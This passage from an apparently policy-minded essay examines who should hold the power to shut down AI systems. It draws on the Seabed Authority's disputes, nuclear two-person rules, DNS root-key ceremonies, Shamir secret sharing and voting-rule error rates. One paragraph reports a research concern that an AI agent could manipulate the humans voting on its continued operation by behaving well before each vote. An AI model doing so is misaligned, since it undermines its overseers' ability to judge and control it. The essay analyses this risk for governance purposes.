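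### An emergency at sea in 2023

The Authority came closest to using emergency powers in November 2023, mainly against protesters. Greenpeace activists had begun to obstruct the *MV Coco*, a ship exploring the Pacific floor for Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. Four of them climbed aboard on November 25.

Two days later Michael Lodge, the Authority's secretary-general, issued "immediate measures" under a regulation that lets him act for up to 90 days until the Council decides. According to the International Seabed Authority's *The Secretary-General of the ISA takes immediate measures* (2023), he called on the protesters to stay 500 meters from the ship and on those aboard not to interfere with its work. He also asked the Netherlands, where Greenpeace's ship was registered, to consider taking action.

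Greenpeace replied that the measures were void and carried on. A Dutch court ordered the activists off the ship on November 30 but refused to impose the 500-meter distance and doubted that Lodge's measures were binding. Lodge accepted in the International Seabed Authority's *Interim Report on the Immediate Measures of the Secretary-General of the Authority* (2024) that the measures were not emergency orders under Article 162, which only the Council can issue. He also conceded that they had been "insufficient to remedy the situation". The protest reportedly ended on December 4.

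One official with temporary authority acted within two days, much faster than a council of 36 governments could have. But he had no ships or police. The Netherlands could have enforced his measures at sea, but it did not formally reply until December 15, according to the International Seabed Authority's *President and Vice-Presidents of the Council issue statement on recent incidents*.

Lodge had a reasonable safety argument, since the activists didn't deny ignoring requests to keep their distance from a ship that was lowering heavy equipment. But he relied mostly on NORI's photographs, videos and daily reports, and his measures protected the company's work, so critics who already thought the Authority was too close to the industry had little reason to change their minds.

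### Doubts about the Authority's neutrality

The International Seabed Authority has a conflict of interest. It has to both protect the seabed and organize its exploitation, and it is meant to have its own mining business, the Enterprise. Members pay for its administration only until it has enough money from other sources, which would include payments from mining. An order to suspend a mine could then reduce the Authority's income.

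Its present funding isn't secure either. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) notes that 49 members, more than a quarter, were at least two years behind with their contributions, and six had never paid anything.

Much of the criticism was about Lodge and his staff. In 2022 The New York Times reported that the Authority had given a company data identifying valuable areas of seabed meant for developing countries. In a press release the same year, campaigners accused the staff and elected officials of preventing an open debate about a deadline that could have let mining begin before the rules were finished (*Countries Issue Desperate Call To Discuss Deep-sea Mining Deadline*, Scoop, 2022). Lodge denied favoring the industry. In August 2024 members replaced him with Leticia Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer, by 79 votes to 34. This was an ordinary election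 at the end of his term, a much healthier way to change direction than Bustani's dismissal.

Under Carvalho, the Authority has been investigating whether companies with exploration contracts are helping to mine outside its rules. In January 2026 she wrote to 21 contractors to ask about anything that could put them in breach. All of them replied that they had nothing to report, which shows how little investigators can learn by asking companies to report on themselves.

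Two of the contractors, NORI and its sister company Tonga Offshore Mining, asked the international court for the seabed to suspend the inquiry. On July 18 the judges refused, but they required the Authority to explain its procedures and questions so that the companies could respond properly. *Before Exploitation Begins* (Hong, 2026) explains that the judges may not replace the Authority's judgment with their own but may check that its procedure is fair. This division of responsibility also looks good for AI. A court could ensure that a company knew the case against it without having to decide whether its model was dangerous.

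The Council extended NORI's contract for five years on July 20, two days after the ruling and while the inquiry was still open. Several governments insisted that the extension was not a judgment on whether NORI had complied. The Council can still act if it finds a breach, so Greenpeace International went too far in arguing that the extension showed companies could use "aggressive lawsuits to avoid consequences". But the inquiry was already a year old, and the Council gave its experts until the summer of 2027 just to clarify matters for the companies.

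### American licenses for mining outside the Authority

The United States never joined the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining in international waters under a 1980 US law. The Metals Company's US subsidiary applied, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration has certified its exploration application, a step toward a license. Conservation groups sued in September and complained that the agency had withheld documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The company expected a decision on its license and mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

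According to Mongabay's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, the American claims in the Pacific's main mining zone cover an area about half the size of everything the Authority has designated for mining in 25 years. Some overlap with areas the Authority has already contracted out or reserved for developing countries.

The International Seabed Authority's emergency power probably couldn't stop a company mining under an American license. The Council could order a suspension, but the company would have no contract with the Authority, and the US government doesn't recognize the Authority's control. Carvalho has said that any unilateral mining would violate international law, and many members agree. The Authority's remaining leverage is over NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining, whose contracts it says the Council could suspend or terminate. Other governments could also act against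 companies that supply ships or buy the metals.

A country that stays outside the Authority may also weaken the rules its members adopt. The members haven't finished their mining code, and Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that talks will resume in March 2027. By July, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a precautionary pause. Governments that favor mining can now argue that further delay will leave the seabed to American companies.

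An AI agency could easily end up in the same position if the United States stayed out. The agency would then have no power to suspend AI systems in the country where that power mattered most, and companies elsewhere would have a reason to move there.

### What helped inspectors stay independent

The United States was unhappy with both Bustani and ElBaradei around the time of the Iraq war, but only ElBaradei kept his job. The simplest explanation is that the Americans found 48 votes against Bustani but never found a majority against ElBaradei. Neither man had much legal protection. A stronger arrangement would give an agency's head a single long term, so nobody could threaten to withhold a second, and would allow dismissal only for misconduct, after an independent hearing.

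An inspection body's independence depends partly on how it gets its money and staff. The American share of the IAEA's budget didn't change what ElBaradei reported in 2003. Fixed contributions from many countries probably helped, because no country could claim to be buying a service. UNSCOM's borrowed staff and equipment did more damage to its independence than the size of any country's contribution, because they gave governments access to the inspections. The Seabed Authority expects income from mining, which would give it a financial reason of its own to keep operations going.

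Inspectors also need to be able to check information for themselves. The OPCW sends samples to laboratories in several countries, which makes it harder for one government to influence a result. The Seabed Authority, by contrast, depends mainly on what companies tell it. An AI agency that relied on developers' own tests would depend on companies in the same way, even if its staff were honest.

Independent inspection depends most on the strongest countries wanting accurate answers, which no charter can ensure. The OPCW's inspectors did their best work when the United States and Russia each wanted proof that the other was disarming. When a major power wanted a particular answer, as over Iraq and Syria, inspectors could still reach an honest conclusion but couldn't make anybody accept it.

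Inspectors may have kept their independence because they had so little power. A government that dislikes an IAEA report can ignore it, so it has little reason to take over the agency. If the agency could switch off an American or Chinese AI company, both governments would fight much harder over who ran it. The record of impartial reports therefore doesn't show that a body with a shutdown switch would be equally impartial.

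### The bodies that governments never created

These cases are a biased sample because they include only bodies that governments were willing to create, and powerful governments tend to accept bodies that have little power over them. The Atomic Development Authority and the 2001 inspection system for biological weapons would have had more intrusive powers, but neither came into being, so nobody knows how well they would have worked.

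The bias makes it hard to say why the existing bodies are weak. International organizations may be bad at exercising power, or governments may have refused to give them any. UNSCOM is slight evidence for the second explanation, since it destroyed many weapons once it had a strong mandate. But Iraq accepted that mandate after a military defeat, and neither the United States nor China is likely to accept an AI agency under similar conditions.

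Focusing on famous disputes creates another bias by making inspectors look worse. The IAEA makes roughly 3,000 inspections and similar visits a year, and hardly anyone hears about them because nothing goes wrong. But most of these visits are in countries that have already decided to cooperate, and a shutdown switch would matter most in a country that hadn't.

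## Dividing the switch among several holders

Companies, governments and international bodies all have reasons to leave some dangerous systems running or to stop some harmless ones. If several of them share the shutdown switch, nobody has to trust any one of them completely. The usual method is a k-of-n rule, under which at least k of the n holders must agree before anyone can use the switch. Armed forces and engineers have used such rules for decades.

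### Two keys for a missile, one president for the order

The United States divides the handling of its nuclear weapons through a two-person rule. At least two people must be present with a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong, according to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*. Some weapons also have a permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching them without a code.

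Launching a Minuteman missile requires agreement within a crew and between crews. The two officers in a crew have to turn their keys together. At one launch center, the switches were 12 feet apart so that nobody could turn both, according to the National Park Service's *ewo countdown*. Turning the keys casts one "launch vote", and the missile needs votes from two crews. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) explains that each squadron of 50 missiles has five crews, so this is a 2-of-5 rule, and the missiles would still launch if three crews refused. Air Force officers quoted in *The myth of the big red button* (Wiese) say that a single crew can't block an authorized launch because other crews can override it.

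None of this limits the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Military leaders can give advice but must then transmit and carry out the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024). Officers must refuse an illegal order, but a crew in an underground bunker wouldn't know why the president had given the order. The two-person rule therefore protects against a rogue crew but not a rogue president. Similarly, a rule that two technicians must shut down a data center together would not restrain an official who ordered the shutdown to punish a company.

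Sometimes control is divided only on paper. Blair (2015), a Princeton researcher and former launch officer, reported that until 1977 the code for unlocking Minuteman missiles was eight zeros, and that every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that this had never been the code. In response, Blair cited a 1973 manual's instruction to keep the code switches at 00000000 under normal conditions. He also says that crew members routinely slept on duty, in violation of the two-person rule. In 1977 the Air Force decided to allow naps so it could use fewer crews, and only then installed panels that needed a code from outside.

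### The people who unlock the internet's root key

When a computer looks up a website's numerical address, a digital signature lets it check that the address is genuine. These signatures all depend on one root signing key. Anyone who stole it could make false addresses look genuine.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets out how people share control of this key, which stays inside tamper-resistant devices at guarded sites. Seven people with no affiliation to the organizations that manage the root hold smartcards or similar credentials, and three must insert theirs before staff can use the key. Every smartcard has the same PIN, 11223344, which is printed in the public policy. The protection comes from keeping the cards with different people and in locked boxes, so the PIN, unlike the eight zeros, isn't meant to keep anyone out.

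If the equipment is destroyed, any five of the seven people who hold pieces of a recovery key can restore the root key from backups. Staff check every year that all seven still have their pieces. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* shows that the people who unlock the root key usually meet four times a year, so they get regular practice.

This arrangement would be far too slow for an AI emergency, because the operator is only required to be able to hold a ceremony on 30 days' notice. It also depends on people turning up, since each signature is valid for at most 21 days and the signatures would eventually run out if the ceremonies stopped. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, IANA changed its policy to let staff prepare extra signatures in advance. The people involved have little to gain by blocking a ceremony, but rival governments sharing an AI switch might gain a lot by blocking each other.

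### How to split a secret

A safe with several padlocks can require several people to open it, but the number of locks grows quickly with the number of people. If any six of eleven scientists must be able to open a cabinet, but no five can, the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist needs 252 keys. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, found a mathematical method that gives each person only one number.

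Suppose we split the secret number 7 among five holders so that any three can recover it. After every calculation, we divide by 17 and keep only the remainder.

1. A dealer picks two random numbers, here 4 and 1, and writes the formula 7 + 4x + x².
2. The dealer puts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in place of x and gives each holder one result. Their shares are 12, 2, 11, 5 and 1.
3. Holders 1, 2 and 3 meet and calculate 3 × 12 − 3 × 2 + 11 = 41. Dividing 41 by 17 leaves 7, the secret.

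Any other three holders can do the same with different multipliers. If only holders 1 and 2 meet, they get 30 plus an unknown share between 0 and 16. Each possible share leads to a different secret, so they learn nothing about it. Real systems use much larger numbers so that nobody can guess the secret.

Shamir also showed how to give some people more influence by giving them more shares. In his example, a company needs three shares to sign a check. The president has three, each vice-president has two and each executive has one. Countries could divide an AI key the same way, although they would probably disagree about who should get the extra shares.

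A dishonest holder can exploit the method. If holder 3 claims to have 12 instead of 11, the others calculate 8 and don't notice the error. Holder 3 knows the answer is one too high and privately works out the real secret. Tompa and Woll showed in *How to Share a Secret with Cheaters* that a small change to the method prevents this. The device that combines the shares also briefly contains the whole key, so someone who controlled the device could copy the key. Newer methods let holders sign together without assembling the key.

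Secret sharing can protect only actions that require a secret. Nobody needs a code to unplug a computer, so secret sharing is more useful for controlling permission to run than an emergency stop. If a chip needs k of n signatures to keep running, n − k + 1 holders can stop it by refusing to sign. With five holders, for example, three can stop the chip if three signatures are required, and any one can if all five are required.

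### How many holders should have to agree

Suppose that five holders each judge correctly 90% of the time, whether or not the system is dangerous, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The table shows how often they would leave a dangerous system running or stop a harmless one.

| Holders who must agree to stop | Missed shutdowns | Wrongful shutdowns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |
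| 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| All 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

This example assumes five holders who are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another. If any one of them can stop the system, a needed shutdown is missed only if all five are wrong, a probability of 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. But a harmless system keeps running only if all five are right, a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%. Requiring all five to agree to a shutdown swaps the two error rates. Under majority rule, either error requires at least three holders to be wrong, so both are less than a tenth as common as with a single holder.

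The best rule depends on what the errors cost, and fewer people should have to approve a shutdown when it is easier to undo. In the earlier invented case, a shutdown costs $1 billion and would prevent $200 billion of harm, and the chance of danger is 2%. Compared with perfect judgment, a single holder's mistakes lose about $500 million on average, while the 3-of-5 rule loses about $42 million and the 2-of-5 rule about $82 million. But if a quick restart cuts the cost of a shutdown to $100 million, the 2-of-5 rule does better, losing about $10 million on average compared with $35 million under the 3-of-5 rule.

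### When holders make the same mistakes

These figures are too optimistic, because real holders' mistakes would be correlated. Suppose all five rely on the same company's records, which mislead everyone 5% of the time. Even if each holder is still right 90% of the time overall, a majority is wrong about 5.1% of the time instead of 0.9%. If any one holder can stop the system, the chance of missing a needed shutdown rises from 0.001% to about 5%. Adding more holders who read the same records would barely help. A separate source of evidence, such as a victim's network logs or an evaluator working inside the company, would help much more.

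Political pressure can do similar damage. If a government controls two of the five holders and wants to stop a harmless system, it needs only one of the other three to make an honest mistake, which has a 27% chance of happening. It has the same chance of protecting a dangerous system. If it controlled a third holder, it could decide every case.

Holders who owe their jobs to the same person shouldn't count as independent. Knight-Boyle makes this point about proposals to require the secretary of defense to approve a nuclear launch, since the president appoints the secretary. The president also appoints the officials who would decide on a shutdown under H.R. 9917, so requiring several of them to agree would add little protection.

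The AI system might also influence the holders. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) designed a system in which people vote on whether an AI agent may keep running. They regard the main unsolved problem as the possibility that the agent could manipulate voters. For example, an agent could behave well before each vote because its record affects how people judge it.

Sharing responsibility may also make people less careful. If holders expect one another to check the evidence and each holder's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, a majority of five will be wrong 16% of the time, compared with 10% for one careful holder.

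### Easy to stop, harder to restart

A k-of-n rule can use different numbers for stopping a system and restarting it. Suppose any two of five holders can stop a system, but four must agree to restart it. If each holder makes a fresh judgment at the restart vote, again with 90% accuracy, a harmless system is stopped and kept off 0.7% of the time, and a dangerous system is left running or wrongly restarted 0.09% of the time. Both error rates are lower than under the 3-of-5 rule, though about 8% of harmless systems are interrupted. The advantage disappears if the holders repeat their first opinion.

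Chandra and colleagues apply the same principle by requiring a larger margin of support to start their agent than to keep it running. The gap also prevents the agent from switching on and off whenever opinion shifts slightly. Voters license the agent for a limited amount of computing, and the license expires unless they renew it.

Chandra and colleagues also try to stop rich participants from dominating. People spend a special currency to support or oppose the agent, and each side's strength is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. This rewards broad support. Five supporters who spend 4 units each get a strength of 100, while one opponent who spends 36 gets 36. The design excludes catastrophic or irreversible harm, for which a fixed safety limit overrides the vote, so somebody else still has to set that limit.

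### A holder who stops systems for advantage

Making a system easy to stop also makes the switch easy to abuse. A government could halt a foreign company's best model just before a product launch, or threaten to do so unless the company made concessions. If two of five holders can stop a system but four must agree to restart it, any two could keep it off forever, because the other three would be one vote short.

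One remedy is to make pauses expire automatically. For instance, a single holder might be able to pause the system for only three days, and extending the pause would require three of the five holders. If the investigation during the pause raised each holder's accuracy from 90% to 99%, a majority would be wrong only about once in 100,000 cases. The disadvantage is that a dangerous system comes back on if the holders can't meet or agree in time. Once a majority has confirmed that a system is dangerous, the system should therefore stay off until enough holders vote to restart it.

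Even if each pause expires, a holder could abuse the power by ordering pauses repeatedly. A three-day pause every month would keep a system off about 10% of the time. Once the other holders had rejected a pause as unjustified, the rules could require the holder who ordered it to get another holder's agreement for future pauses. Even then, a single well-timed pause could do lasting harm to a rival.

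Rapid court review would help against longer shutdowns, but it would have to be much faster than in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, where the California court took almost six months to rule on the supply chain designation. A national law could give a judge five days to decide whether the evidence supported a shutdown order, but no court could easily force a major power to accept its ruling in a dispute between rival governments.

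A public log of who ordered each stop, when and why would make a political motive easier to spot. If a stop was ordered because of a security flaw, the log could leave out details that would help hackers until the flaw is fixed. With such a log, the Commerce Department would have had to give at least a summary of its reasons for the June shutdown of Anthropic's models. But a log restrains only holders who care about their reputation.

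Compensation is harder to design. If a government had to pay the company $100 million after every false alarm but gained nothing from preventing a disaster, it would have a reason to ignore real danger. It seems better to compensate the victims of honest mistakes from a common fund and make a holder pay only if it is found to have acted in bad faith. Each government could leave a deposit in advance, because it would be difficult to collect from an unwilling one afterward.

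Regular drills reveal missing contacts, lost keys and broken switches, though they do little against a dishonest holder. ControlAI notes that Washington and Moscow send test messages over their hotline every hour. Holders of an AI switch could test their communications that often at almost no cost and save full shutdowns for rarer drills.

### Chips that need several signatures

Some researchers want to build divided control into AI chips, so that a large training run can start only after several parties have approved it with digital signatures. Ansari compares this to the two-person rule. A government could then refuse its signature without sending anyone to the data center. One version would require approval from every government in a group, and another from only a majority.

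In April 2026, Ansari reported that no prototype of the technology existed and rated the idea "speculative", the lowest of his four grades. The unsolved problems include who chooses the signatories, how they look after their keys, how much delay the approvals would add and what happens if a signatory doesn't answer.

An unanswered request could be a serious problem if chips need frequent renewals to keep running. Suppose five governments must all sign a renewal every day, and each independently fails to respond 1% of the time. The chips would then stop by accident about 18 times a year. If any three signatures were enough, they would stop by accident less than once a century. But no single government could then stop the chips by refusing to sign, which is the protection a suspicious government would want most.

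The most ambitious design, described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, would put each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that enforces the agreed rules. If someone tried to break in, the enclosure could erase its secret keys or permanently disable the chip. Everyone would need to be able to inspect the design, since rivals wouldn't accept a security system that only one of them understood. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that there may be no organization that all parties would trust to look deeply into their AI programs.

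*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers several ways for rival states to get hardware they can trust. They could examine an existing design, develop a new one together or use redundant designs. With redundant designs, a chip might contain one security processor from each side and run only if both agreed. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that older chips could get only some of these features, if any.

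Treaty designers don't have to wait for such chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four would require an authority's approval before training and four include kill switches, but seven include on-site inspectors. The paper's own fallback is to keep all AI chips in monitored buildings, where the operator can cut the power from a single point. This is much simpler than shared signatures, but the host government could expel the inspectors and turn the power back on. The paper assesses only whether such measures are technically possible, not whether governments would accept them.

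### Which jobs each holder could do

Dividing the switch doesn't have to mean that everybody votes on everything. The four jobs need different skills, so different organizations could do them.

| Candidate | Jobs it could do best | What it shouldn't do alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI company | Detect trouble, order an immediate stop and carry it out | Restart a system after a serious incident |
| National government | Order a stop when the company won't, and make operators obey | Extend a stop for months, or restart a system for favored users |
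| International body | Check the evidence and advise on a restart | Order a shutdown that a major power opposes |

Cloud providers would help carry out orders, and independent evaluators would help detect trouble and check whether a repair had worked. A court could review long shutdowns. ControlAI likewise wants companies and governments to have their own switches, with an international one for dangers that affect everyone.

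For a divided switch to work, the company and the government must each be able to order a temporary stop without the other's permission. If both had to agree, the company could protect its profits by refusing. Restarting should require the consent of both, preferably after an independent check. That gives the government a veto it could abuse, as it arguably did in June when it won promises about Anthropic's future models. A time limit and a court could restrain the veto, but only if the government obeys the court.

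An international body has the weakest claim to decide on a shutdown, because it couldn't enforce an unpopular order. But it could give the other holders evidence independent of the company or government under suspicion, so they would be less likely to make the same mistake.

### The objection that division is too slow

Opponents of dividing nuclear launch authority argue that a president may have less than ten minutes to respond to an attack. Knight-Boyle quotes Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, as saying the launch system is "designed for speed and decisiveness". She rejects generic proposals for a second approver, partly because that person might be dead, out of reach or unwilling to agree. She also thinks letting an unelected official overrule the president would be undemocratic. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, was more worried that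 time pressure would push a president into retaliating in haste.

The objection about speed is also sound when several holders must agree on an urgent AI shutdown. Suppose five holders would take 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 2 hours, 6 hours and a day to decide. The shutdown takes 2 hours if three must agree and a day if all five must. But if any one of them can order it, it takes 10 minutes, and adding holders can't slow it down.

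In January 2025, Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey reintroduced a bill that would require Congress to approve a nuclear first strike, but Lieu's AI bill lets one secretary order a shutdown after consulting two other officials. These positions are consistent because people can undo most AI shutdowns, unlike a nuclear strike.

The United States has also tried giving nuclear authority to military commanders to save time. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower began letting some commanders use nuclear weapons in response to a major attack if they couldn't reach him in time. Standing orders later called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson restricted those orders in 1968, and the government gradually withdrew the commanders' authority. General Robert Kehler, who later commanded US nuclear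 forces, told Knight-Boyle that people had come to see that "the risks outweighed the benefits".

Giving someone authority in advance is much safer when they can only use it to stop an AI system, but wrongly closing a data center that hospitals depend on could still kill people. One holder could therefore stop a test or suspend an account alone, while closing a data center would require a second holder's agreement, even if that took longer.
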